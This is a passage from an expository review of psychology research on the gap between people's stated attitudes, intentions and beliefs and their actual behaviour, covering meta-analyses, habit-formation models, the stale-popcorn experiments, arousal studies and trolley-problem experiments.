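The standard example is Davidson and Jaccard's *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (1979). They surveyed married women about their attitudes at several levels of specificity, then recorded who used oral contraceptives over the next two years.

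| What the women evaluated | Correlation with using oral contraceptives |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Oral contraceptives | .32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | .53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | .57 |

The first correlation is close to zero because a woman can approve of birth control but use a method other than the pill, or want a child. She can also think the pill is good in general but bad for her own health, which is why asking about using it improves the prediction so much. Naming the two-year period improves it only a little more.

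A specific question about attitudes predicts behaviour better partly because it is almost a question about the act itself, but for the same reason it explains less. Knowing that a woman favours taking the pill over the next two years does little to explain why she takes it. She may also have been taking it already, in which case her answer partly describes her existing behaviour.

Under the principle, a general attitude should predict a general measure of conduct, so specific questions are not always better. Concern for the environment, for example, should predict how much a person does for it over a year better than it predicts whether they recycle one bottle. Juliet's belief that the races are equally intelligent is also very general, so the principle gives little reason to expect it to predict the grade she gives one essay.

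### The current figures

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together six meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). All the studies measured attitudes or intentions first and behaviour later. On average, attitudes correlated .30 with behaviour, and intentions correlated .42. The last two columns below give the correlations adjusted for past behaviour.

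| Behaviour | Attitude | Intention | Attitude, allowing for past behaviour | Intention, allowing for past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condom use | .38 | .45 | .29 | .38 |
| Exercise | .30 | .42 | .12 | .18 |
| Child health | .31 | .49 | .14 | .27 |
| Driving | .42 | .58 | .17 | .30 |
| Health in general | .27 | .40 | .14 | .23 |
| Various behaviours | .29 | .41 | .09 | .15 |
| Average | .30 | .42 | .14 | .22 |

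To see what a correlation of .30 means, suppose researchers rank 200 people by how favourable they are to exercise and split them into two equal halves. They then split the same people into a more active half and a less active half. If attitude and activity were unrelated, 50 of the 100 more favourable people would be in the more active half. With a correlation of .30, about 65 would be, compared with 35 of the 100 less favourable people.

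Those numbers apply if researchers calculated the correlation of .30 after dividing people into halves, which discards information about how favourable or active each person is. More typically, the correlation comes from detailed scores with a bell-shaped spread, and the split is then nearer 60 to 40. For intentions, with a correlation of .42, the split is 71 to 29 by the first calculation and about 64 to 36 by the second.

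Using an attitude to guess which half a person belongs to is therefore better than tossing a coin, but the guess would still be wrong 35 to 40 times in 100. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of .30 "medium". A correlation of that size may be good enough for a health service deciding which groups to write to, but it is much less helpful to a friend who wants to know whether Anna will cycle to work tomorrow.

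Both correlations fall by about half when researchers control for past behaviour. In effect, they compare people who had behaved alike and check whether those with more favourable attitudes or firmer intentions went on to do more. Most of the apparent predictive power of attitudes comes from people continuing to do what they already do. Habit is one possible reason. People may also come to like what they already do, and lasting circumstances, such as living near a gym, can affect both past and future behaviour.

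Conner and Norman add that the lower figures may understate how well attitudes predict behaviour, because studies usually measure past and future behaviour with the same kind of question, which can make the two look more alike than they are. The intention figure of .22 still suggests that Machiavelli's recruiter, who trusted a man's record more than his promises, would have lost some information by ignoring the promises.

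Many of these studies also measure behaviour by asking people what they did, so they partly compare one self-report with another. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) describes a review in which intentions and people's sense of control over the behaviour together accounted for 31% of the differences between people in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour. In another review, of physical activity, the figures were 26% and 12%. The average correlations therefore probably somewhat overstate how well what people say predicts what they do.

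### When intentions predict well

Intentions predict behaviour much better when they don't change. Across seven studies that Conner and Norman (2022) describe, stable intentions correlated .60 with behaviour, while unstable ones correlated .27. Much of the gap between intentions and behaviour may therefore come from people who changed their minds before it was time to act. Someone who plans on Monday to swim on Friday, but decides on Wednesday to rest instead, does not show weakness of will in Aristotle's sense, because by Friday they no longer judge that they should swim.

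Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is hard to reach or competes with other goals. Several studies found a weaker link between intentions and health behaviour among people living in deprived circumstances. In their 2025 review, Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for these people because they have less money, time and opportunity to pursue it. If so, a person may fail to do what they intended despite being as sincere and determined as someone who succeeds.

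Attitudes predict behaviour better when people hold them strongly. In a study of precautions against COVID-19, researchers tested eight features that might make an attitude stronger, including how certain people were and how much they knew. When they tested all eight together, only two still made a difference. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people considered them important, and when their feelings about the precaution agreed with their reasoned assessment of it. In general, how pleasant people expect an activity to be is a better predictor of their behaviour than how useful they think it is.

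### Does changing an intention change behaviour?

A correlation does not show that intentions cause behaviour. A person who has always run may intend to run tomorrow because they know their habits, and would have run without forming any intention. To find out whether intentions have an effect of their own, researchers need to change them and see whether behaviour changes.

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, such as a persuasive message, or to a comparison group, and in which the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatment raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention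 but only about 64% on behaviour.

These experiments are better evidence than the correlations that intentions affect behaviour. Experiments with larger effects on intentions also tended to have larger effects on behaviour. The link was weaker for exercise. Conner and Norman's 2025 review describes a meta-analysis of 11 experiments in which a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of only 0.15 in physical activity.

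Even in a randomized experiment, researchers cannot change an intention directly. They change what people hear, practise or receive, which may affect behaviour in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they can carry out the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments in which the treatment changed intentions by only 0.07 of a standard deviation, but behaviour changed by 0.20. So changes in intention cannot account for the whole 0.36 change in behaviour in the main group of experiments.

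If treatments typically change behaviour by about 0.20 standard deviations other than by changing intentions, the remaining 0.16 accompanied an additional change of 0.59 in intentions. Behaviour therefore changed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of change in intentions. This estimate is uncertain because the two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways, but it is fairly close to the correlation of .22 that remains after allowing for past behaviour. Intentions do seem to affect conduct, though by less than the correlation of .42 suggests.

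The result is similar for attitudes. In 87 experimental tests, treatments that changed attitudes by 0.47 of a standard deviation changed behaviour by 0.38. According to Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, attitudes affect behaviour by changing intentions. The experiments support this only in part, because the change in intentions did not account for all of the change in behaviour.

### People who intend to exercise and do not

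Researchers also count how many people fail to do what they intend, which is easier to picture than a correlation. In 2023, Feil and colleagues combined 22 studies of exercise, covering 29,600 adults. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, 47.6% of the people who intended to be physically active did not do what they intended. The researchers also sorted everyone in the studies into four groups, whose shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

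| | Exercised as much as intended, or more | Did not exercise as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to exercise | 4.2% | 26.0% |

People who intended to exercise did not always do so, but few people exercised without intending to. About nine in ten of those who exercised had intended to, while only about one in seven of those without the intention exercised anyway. A stated intention not to exercise predicted behaviour better than a stated intention to exercise.

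In LaPiere's study, by contrast, a "no" predicted behavior poorly. The difference may lie in what happens by default. Someone who says "no" to exercising can follow through without doing anything. Restaurant staff normally serve whoever comes in, so refusing would have taken effort. In both cases, people were more likely to fail to do what they said when it meant departing from the usual course.

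The 48% failure rate is compatible with the correlation of .42, though it may sound much worse. The four shares in the table correspond to a correlation of about .37 between intending to exercise and doing it. It is true both that nearly half of intentions fail and that intention is one of the better predictors of exercise. Neither figure shows why people failed. The 33% who intended to exercise and did not must include some who were ill or had changed their minds, as well as some who still thought they should exercise.

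### Why a single belief predicts so little

In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) examine beliefs such as "vaccines save lives" or "the climate is changing", which predict conduct less well than attitudes or intentions do. They define a belief as a judgement of how likely something is to exist, have a certain quality or lead to a certain result. They leave dispositions to act out of this definition so that they can measure belief and conduct separately.

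In a synthesis of many meta-analyses, beliefs correlated on average .17 with behaviour, .11 with health behaviour and .07 with environmental behaviour. If people are split into halves on each measure, a correlation of .17 means that about 58% of those with stronger beliefs are in the half that does more, compared with 42% of those with weaker beliefs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figures are closer to 55% and 45%.

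In one set of studies, belief in a conspiracy about COVID-19 correlated between -.04 and .20 with risky behaviour measured at the same time, and no more than .12 with behaviour measured later. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín point out that many more Americans believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump than stormed the Capitol in January 2021. Journalists and many researchers assume a much stronger connection between belief and behaviour, for example when they blame low vaccination rates on conspiracy theories.

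A single belief may fail to predict behaviour partly because it competes with others. A woman may believe that a vaccine is safe but not have it because she expects it to hurt or take up her afternoon. In Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, her attitude to getting vaccinated sums up all of these beliefs, each weighted by how good or bad she finds the outcome, which helps explain why attitudes predict behaviour better than individual beliefs. Circumstances also matter. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín say that whether people follow health recommendations depends mainly on their access to health services.

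Their own explanation is that a belief affects behaviour only when the person infers from it that they should do something, a step called a belief-to-behaviour inference. Suppose a man believes a dangerous virus is spreading. To act on this, he might have to conclude that he could catch it, that a vaccine would protect him, and that he should therefore make an appointment. If he doesn't reach all of these conclusions, he can sincerely believe the virus is spreading and still do nothing about it.

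According to this theory, people are more likely to make the inference when they want to decide what to do than when they only want information. The man might read about the virus every evening out of curiosity and never think of making an appointment. A belief should also have less influence when more steps separate it from action, especially if the person is tired or distracted. For example, the belief that a virus exists is further from action than the belief that getting vaccinated will protect one's family. With practice, people can learn to make the inference automatically.

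The theory would explain why beliefs often have little effect, but the low correlations do not prove it. Competing beliefs, poor access to services, or a mismatch between a general belief and a specific act could also produce low correlations. A direct test would measure whether people had drawn the inference, or prompt some of them to draw it, and check whether their belief then predicted their behaviour better.

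The idea resembles Aristotle's account of people who hold a general rule but do not apply it to the case in front of them. Aristotle blamed passion, but Granados Samayoa and Albarracín's account does not require it, because a person may never have asked what their belief meant for their own behaviour. The theory also partly agrees with Hume, since one of its conditions for a belief to influence conduct is that the person has a goal of acting.

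## How do habits come to govern action?

Habit probably helps explain why past behaviour accounted for so much in the studies of attitudes and intentions. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes research on bus travel, fast food and exercise in which attitudes and intentions predicted what people did if they had no strong habit, but predicted little if they had one. This held only for habits that people had formed by acting often in the same setting, not in varied settings.

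### From a cue to an action

A habit usually begins with a goal. Anna, who promised to cycle to work and then drove, first took the car because she wanted to get there quickly. Every morning she sees the keys on the same hook, picks them up and walks to the car. Each repetition strengthens the link in her memory between the cue (the keys) and the response (driving). Eventually the sight of the keys brings driving to mind, and it may also make her less likely to think of cycling. Unless something interrupts her, she then drives without deciding to.

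In one experiment that Neal and colleagues describe, researchers showed habitual runners words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly for the runners to notice them. These words made running come to mind more readily. Words for the runners' goals did not, although those goals had presumably led them to take up running.

Habit can start an action or help someone carry out an action they have decided on. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, call these habitual instigation and habitual execution. If Anna sees the rain and decides to drive, she still steers and changes gear out of habit, but it is her decision that breaks her promise to cycle. If she is halfway to work before she remembers the bicycle, habit started the drive. Habitual instigation can therefore make a person's conduct depart from what they sincerely said they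 would do.

The distinction between habit starting an action and habit carrying one out is less clear for actions with many steps. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, gives the example of a driver who means to buy milk after work but, while thinking about an email, turns left towards home. The driver decided to make the trip but turned left out of habit. If the turn counts as an action of its own, habit started it; otherwise, habit carried out the trip badly.

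### A model in which reward plays no direct part

Rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food may keep pressing when they are full, or after researchers have paired the food with a toxin. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out one explanation, that the animal has stored a value for pressing based on past rewards and acts on that value instead of working out what pressing will bring now. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a simpler explanation in *Habits without Values* (2019). In their model, repeating an action strengthens the habit, whether or not the action brings a reward.

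Each action available in a situation has a habit strength, H, between 0 and 1. After every choice, the model updates all of the strengths:

- for the action taken, new H = H + α × (1 − H)
- for every other action, new H = H − α × H

Collingwood writes the update as a single equation, in which habit strength, H, moves towards 1 if the agent took the action and towards 0 if it did not. The learning rate, α, sets how fast H changes. The equation has no reward term, but reward still affects habits indirectly, because agents tend to repeat rewarded actions. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, who developed the model, describe this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* as behaviour being "passed on" from goal-directed control to habit.

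The agent also learns how much each action is currently worth to it. The model combines this value with habit strength to give what Collingwood calls the "drive" towards an action. In simplified form:

drive = w × habit strength + (1 − w) × current value

The weight, w, says how much habit counts. The agent usually chooses the action with the greater drive, but not always.

Suppose that α is 0.1, w is 0.6, and an agent has performed an old action 20 times, starting from a habit strength of zero. The first repetition adds 0.1 to H and the twentieth adds only a little over 0.01, bringing H to 0.88. Circumstances then change so that the old action is worth 0 and a new one, which the agent has never tried, is worth 1. In the first row of the table, the drive towards the old action is still greater. The later rows show what happens as the agent repeats the new one.

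| Times the agent has done the new action | Habit strength, old | Habit strength, new | Drive, old | Drive, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

If this agent could report which action it now valued, it would name the new one but still usually perform the old one. It would not be lying, and no strong desire would have overcome its judgement. After it has done the new action twice, value and habit together favour the new action, but the old habit is still much stronger than the new one. If both actions were worth 0 to the agent for a day, it would tend to go back to the old one. The new habit becomes as strong as the old one only after six repetitions.

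An agent that always chose the action with the greater drive would never try the new action, and each repetition of the old one would entrench it. In the model, choices are partly random, so the agent can still try the new action. Multiplying both habit strength and value by 10 makes choices less random, and the agent in the first row then picks the new action about 22% of the time. A flat tyre or a lost key might likewise lead a person to try something new.

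The example depends heavily on the weight, w. If w were 0.5, the drives in the first row would be 0.44 and 0.50, and the new action would have the advantage. In the full model, w changes from one choice to the next. It rises when some habits are much stronger than others, and falls when the agent's choice of action greatly affects its reward. The model measures that effect by counting each action in proportion to how often the agent takes it. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the measure is 0.50 for an agent that takes each equally often, but 0.14 for one that takes the same action 98 times in 100. So an agent that almost always takes the same action comes to rely on habit more, even if the alternatives are worth much less or much more.

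Miller and colleagues simulated a longer version of the same change. For 1,000 trials, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did. Then they swapped the reward rates. The simulated agent soon learned that B was worth more, but its habit kept favouring A until long after the swap, when the agent was choosing B more consistently.

Researchers have also applied the equation to real records. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* uses it to estimate how habitually physicians dismissed a computer warning. The records went back to the day the warning was introduced, so every physician's habit strength could start at zero. Nobody knew the right learning rate, so the researchers tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The choice makes a large difference. Twenty dismissals in a row give a habit strength of 0.88 at the highest rate but only 0.18 at the lowest. At that rate, a physician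 would need about 210 dismissals in a row to reach 0.88.

### Is repetition enough?

The model shows only that repetition without reward could produce habits. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) points out that researchers tested the model on a computer simulation, not on living creatures.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's choices become habitual because of their value or their frequency. The two are hard to separate in everyday life because people choose valuable things more often. In one task, the researchers varied the value of the options separately from how often people chose them. In another, people followed instructions about what to choose and earned nothing for any choice. The more often people had chosen something during training, the stronger their habit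 was in the later test. Nebe and colleagues conclude that habits may form without any external reward.

Some evidence also comes from the brain. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger better known for signalling unexpected rewards, in a region of the mouse brain called the tail of the striatum. When Collingwood compared several models of these recordings, the signal was better explained by how unexpected the animal's own action was than by how unexpected the reward was. The same quantity drives learning in Miller's equation, where it is the difference between what the agent did and what its habit strength predicted.

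Other results suggest that reward matters more directly. *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation* followed people trying to take vitamin C regularly. Each repetition strengthened the habit more in people who found taking it pleasant or satisfying in itself, which Miller's equation can account for only if the learning rate depends on pleasure. Believing that the vitamin was useful made no such difference. If this holds more widely, being convinced that something is good for you may get you to do it, but it won't make the habit form faster.

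*The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* reports that, across 80 everyday activities, the more rewarding people found an activity, the more habitual it tended to be. This is weaker evidence against the model, because the model would predict the same pattern if people repeat what they enjoy.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers have struggled to create habits in people at all. The usual test trains someone to make a response for a reward, then makes the reward worthless, for instance by letting them eat until they are tired of it. Someone who keeps responding has formed a habit. Nebe and colleagues write that only one laboratory study had produced habits in people by lengthening the training, and that two larger studies could not repeat the result. Sanne de Wit and colleagues, who reported the failed attempts, found that their participants mostly still adjusted their behavior when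 the reward's value changed.

These failures show that psychologists cannot yet reliably produce the habits that the theory describes, but people may still have such habits. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving to work, and the change in the reward may be so obvious that people stop and think. In the study by Nebe and colleagues, the laboratory measures of habit also did not agree with each other, and were unrelated to how habitual people said they were in daily life. Some of the tests may not measure habit, or there may be several kinds of habit.

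Time pressure makes habits easier to observe. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people who must respond within about 600 milliseconds cannot override a habitual response. Miller's model cannot explain this, because it predicts which action the agent will take but not how long the agent will need to choose. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, keep Miller's rule for learning habits but change how the agent chooses. In their model, a preference for each action builds up until one reaches a threshold. Current goals affect how fast each preference grows, and habit gives the familiar action a head start. If the head start is large, the preference for the familiar action may reach the threshold before goals have had much effect. On this account, Anna would be more likely to reach for the keys when she is late.

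### Eating stale popcorn

Neal and colleagues tried to interrupt habits that people already had. They invited 98 people to a campus cinema to watch 15 minutes of film trailers, and gave each of them water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour old or a week old and stale. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos.

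People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, rating it below the middle of the scale. But at the cinema, they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn at the cinema from a box with a handle on one side. The researchers told them which hand to hold the box with, so that people in half the sessions ate with the left hand and people in the other half ate with the right. Eating with the unaccustomed hand should make the habit harder to carry out, although the cinema is still there to trigger it. The table shows how much the share of the box people ate changed when the popcorn was stale.

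| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, first experiment | 30 points less | 20 points less | 10 points less |
| Meeting room | 11 points less | 17 points less | 23 points less |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 points less | 1 point less | 9 points more |
| Cinema, other hand | no difference | 6 points less | 13 points less |

The figures are percentage points of a full box. In the cinema, the effect of staleness shrank as habits grew stronger, and disappeared in the second experiment when people used their usual hand. The effect grew with habit strength in the meeting room or when people used their other hand. The result for people with weak habits who used the other hand is odd, but they ate so little of either kind that staleness may not have been able to reduce the amount further.

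This is unusually direct evidence that habit can cause a gap between what people say and what they do. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility cannot explain the gap, because people rated the same popcorn they had just been eating. In a pilot study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good, but that was evidently not why some people in the main study finished theirs.

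The evidence is weaker than this account implies. Strong-habit eaters in the first experiment ate 10 points less of the stale popcorn, a difference that could easily be due to chance but does not rule out an effect of freshness. When strong-habit eaters used their other hand, the 13-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The overall pattern in both experiments was narrowly significant, but not after the researchers allowed for how much each person liked the popcorn. The people in the meeting room and those at the cinema may also have differed in more than their surroundings, since the first group had answered flyers and the second had come to see a film.

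The researchers measured habit with a single question about how often people had eaten popcorn at the cinema. This fits Miller's model, in which frequency is what matters, but frequent eaters may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. The experiment is also better evidence about continuing to eat than about deciding to eat, because the researchers handed everyone a box and left out the 31 people who refused it or ate nothing.

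### How much of daily life is habitual?

Rebar and colleagues tried to estimate how common habits are outside the laboratory. Six times a day for a week, they asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing, whether they had started it out of habit, whether they were carrying it out habitually, and whether they intended to do it. According to Particle News' *Nearly 90% of daily actions are performed automatically, study finds*, participants answered about 85% of the prompts, producing 3,755 reports.

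Habit had started 65% of the reported activities, and people were carrying out 88% of them habitually. They said that 76% were in line with their intentions. The figure for starting is more relevant to whether people do what they say than the 88% that news coverage emphasised, because someone who has decided to cook dinner may chop the onions automatically and still be doing what they intended. Exercise was an exception. Habit started it more often than it started other activities, but people were less likely to carry it out automatically.

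Particle News also reports that 46% of activities were both habitual and intentional, and takes this as a sign that routines often support people's goals. If "habitual" here means started by habit, then about 19% of all activities were started by habit but not intended, 30% were intended but not started by habit, and about 5% were neither. But if habit and intention were unrelated, 65% of intended activities would still have been started by habit, and the overlap would be about 49% of all activities. The actual overlap is slightly lower, so it shows that habit and intention often coincide, but not that people's habits are especially likely to serve their intentions.

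All of these figures are self-reported. Someone who is washing up when the phone buzzes may well say they meant to, even if they never decided to, because they have no other explanation. People also often overlook their own habits. The figures could therefore be too high or too low, and the fact that questionnaires and laboratory tests did not agree in Nebe and colleagues' study is a reason not to treat 65% as precise. The sample was also small and consisted of people who were easy to recruit. The study makes it hard to believe that people deliberate about most of what they do, but it doesn't show whether habit starts half of their actions or three-quarters.

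### Do habits serve goals?

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, argued that once a habit has formed, the setting triggers the response directly, without a goal. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) disagreed, arguing that goals drive habitual behaviour as they do any other behaviour. On their view, a commuter picks up her car keys because she wants to get to work, even if she isn't thinking about it, and she would soon stop if the car no longer got her there.

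Both sides can accept that most habits began as ways of getting something, but they disagree about whether a goal still drives the habit when it operates. The case of the driver who goes home without the milk seems to support Wood and Neal, because the driver meant to go to the shop. Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that the driver also wanted to get home. That reply is hard to test, as is Hume's theory of motives.

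The popcorn experiments allow a better test. In the second one, people with stronger habits ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their other hand, as one would expect if they had been following a practised routine, though this result is among the weaker ones. These people were also more likely to describe eating popcorn in broad terms, such as "part of the movie experience", so they may have eaten the stale popcorn for a proper evening at the cinema more than for the taste. But eating with the other hand would serve that goal just as well, so the goal would not explain why they ate less.

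In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) respond to the claim that habits depend on goals. They cite animal studies, brain research and direct tests of whether habits depend on unconscious goals. They also reanalysed data on action slips, in which people make a familiar response by mistake. The familiar response came to mind whatever people were trying to do, but people could also perform it while pursuing a goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal therefore drop the idea that habits and goals must conflict, but still maintain that a habit does not need a goal to trigger it.

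The philosophers Kalis and Ometto argue that people perform many habitual actions intentionally and for reasons. This need not conflict with what Wood and colleagues found. Anna can truthfully explain that she drives because it is quicker. That may be why she formed the habit and has never tried to break it, even though the sight of the keys prompts her to drive on a given morning. Her explanation is misleading only if her colleagues take it to mean that she will stop driving as soon as cycling becomes quicker.

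The strongest support for Kruglanski and Szumowska comes from experiments in which people come to strongly dislike a reward. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed studies in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people to do something that earns it. Letting people eat their fill of the reward did not weaken this tendency, but making the reward thoroughly unattractive weakened it a great deal.

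Miller's model can account for that finding without making habits depend on goals. In the worked example, the old action had a value of 0 and a drive of 0.53, compared with 0.40 for the new one. If the old action were harmful, with a value of −1, its drive would fall to 0.13 and the agent would usually choose the new action, although the old habit would be as strong as before. Stale popcorn was unpleasant but not revolting, so it may have been too weak a test of what habitual eaters would tolerate. They might have refused popcorn that had once made them sick, though some rats in the older experiments kept pressing the lever for food that researchers had paired with a toxin.

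## How do emotion and the immediate situation override stated principles?

Emotion and temptation can lead people away from what they profess, as habit can even without strong feeling. Machiavelli describes conspirators who resolved in private to kill a man and lost their nerve in front of him. People usually state their principles when they are calm and have nothing to gain by breaking them, but they also have to follow those principles when they are frightened, angry, aroused or tempted. Bayle and Hume thought that people at such moments often act on passion instead. Psychologists add that people in one state misjudge what they will want in another, an error known as the hot-cold empathy gap.

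*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) lists several examples of how people's current state affects their choices about the future. People who have just eaten are less likely than hungry people to choose a high-calorie snack for a set time in the future. In a study of heroin users, those who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as those who answered before receiving theirs.

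The error matters because people who do not expect a feeling take no precautions against it. A teenager who sincerely believes in "just say no" may see no reason to carry a condom.

### Sexual arousal and stated choices

Ariely and Loewenstein had 35 male Berkeley students answer questions in private by moving a marker on a laptop between "no" (0) and "yes" (100). In some sessions the men were in their ordinary state, and in others they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs and could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75% or more. The main comparison covers the 24 men who answered in both states, at least a day apart.

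| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you did not know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying after your date said no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug to improve your chance of sex? | 5 | 26 |
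| Can a woman still get pregnant if you withdraw before ejaculating? | 92 | 92 |

The last row shows that the men were as sure of this risk when aroused as when calm, but their willingness to act on what they knew changed. Arousal had no significant overall effect on the eight questions about unsafe sex, probably because it is expected to raise some of those answers and lower others. The eight published averages have a mean of about 67 for calm men and 66 for aroused men, so the changes nearly cancel out.

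Twelve of the men answered when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again. Their answers the second time they were calm did not differ significantly from the first, so having recently been aroused apparently did not change what they professed when calm.

The experiment compares two self-reports, and nobody observed what the men did with a partner. It is evidence of a gap between words and actions only if the answers given while aroused are closer to actual conduct. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect they are but could not check. Arousal might also have made the men more honest without changing what they wanted. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that arousal should then have affected answers to embarrassing questions more than answers to harmless ones, but the effects were fairly similar.

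Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raise the possibility that the aroused men answered carelessly because they had to switch between photographs, an arousal scale and the questions. On the questions where arousal should raise the score, the average rose from 36 to 53, but random clicking would also have moved it towards 50.

Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students, who listened to either erotic or neutral stories. The erotic stories raised students' estimates of how likely they were to engage in risky, unusual or coercive sexual acts. They did not raise estimates for impulsive behaviour unrelated to sex, which careless clicking would also have raised. The effect appeared in both women and men, and ranged from about half to nearly one standard deviation.

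Those figures leave out 35 people whose reported arousal did not match the story they heard. With everyone included, the effect was weaker, and in the second experiment it was no longer significant. Excluding people because of how they reacted to a treatment is risky, since the remaining groups may differ in other ways. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis on the same question, also found a smaller effect than the 2006 study.

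Crosby and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment that comes closer to measuring conduct, in which sexually aroused men and women took more risks at blackjack. This result is hard to reconcile with Imhoff and Schmidt's finding that arousal affects only sexual choices. Arousal probably changes what people say they would do, though by less than the table suggests. How much it changes what they do with a partner is still unknown.

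### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers in Cambridge a choice they believed was real. Each received £20 and met someone posing as another volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to this person, and the full £1 cancelled it. A random draw would multiply whatever money they kept, up to a maximum of £200. After each choice, they saw the person's hand react on what they believed was a live video. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

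People who only read about the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, whereas people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, but everyone in the real version did. Of 88 people asked to predict the result, 74% expected people to inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

A second study casts doubt on the obvious explanation that real money led people to abandon the principle of not hurting others. Fifteen people went through the same procedure, including the meeting and a mild sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They "kept" about as much as the people with real money. Two less detailed hypothetical versions gave results in between. Fifteen people are too few to prove that real money makes no difference, but if it had been the main cause, they should have kept much less.

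FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who read a bare description have to imagine the rest, and so rely on the duty not to harm. The format may also matter, because the readers faced a stark choice between sparing someone and profiting from their pain, while the others made 20 small decisions and could compromise on each. Those who made the small decisions paid an average of about 37p a round to soften the shocks. They had also felt the weakest shock and rated it at about 3 out of 10 for pain, so some may have kept their principle and decided that the harm was minor.

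The experiment shows that answers to a brief moral question can be a very poor guide to what similar people do, and that answers to a more detailed question can be a much better guide, broadly as Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would suggest. It does not show that anyone acted against their own answer, because different people took part in the two versions.

### One mouse or five

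The trolley problem asks whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a milder version with mice. Students in Ghent first answered ten written trolley-style dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a very painful shock from the five mice to the one. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

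Among students who only imagined the mice, 34% let the shock go to the five, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice. This result fits poorly with the idea that emotion overrides principle. According to a leading theory of moral judgement, strong feeling makes people reluctant to do harm themselves, so more students should have refused to press the button when the mice were real.

The students' answers to the ten dilemmas did not significantly predict what they did in the laboratory, but did predict how they felt about it. Those who had approved of sacrificing one to save many had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable.

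The same ten answers did predict what the other students said about the imaginary mice, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that such dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between the two groups in how well the answers predicted the choice. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for that comparison. The students were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, but excluding the 12 who were certain of it did not change the results.

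In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later, larger and more realistic study, 794 people decided whether to let two human volunteers receive a real, painful shock or give it to a third instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict what people did. The study's summary calls the link moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. When people faced the choice a second time, about a third switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly.

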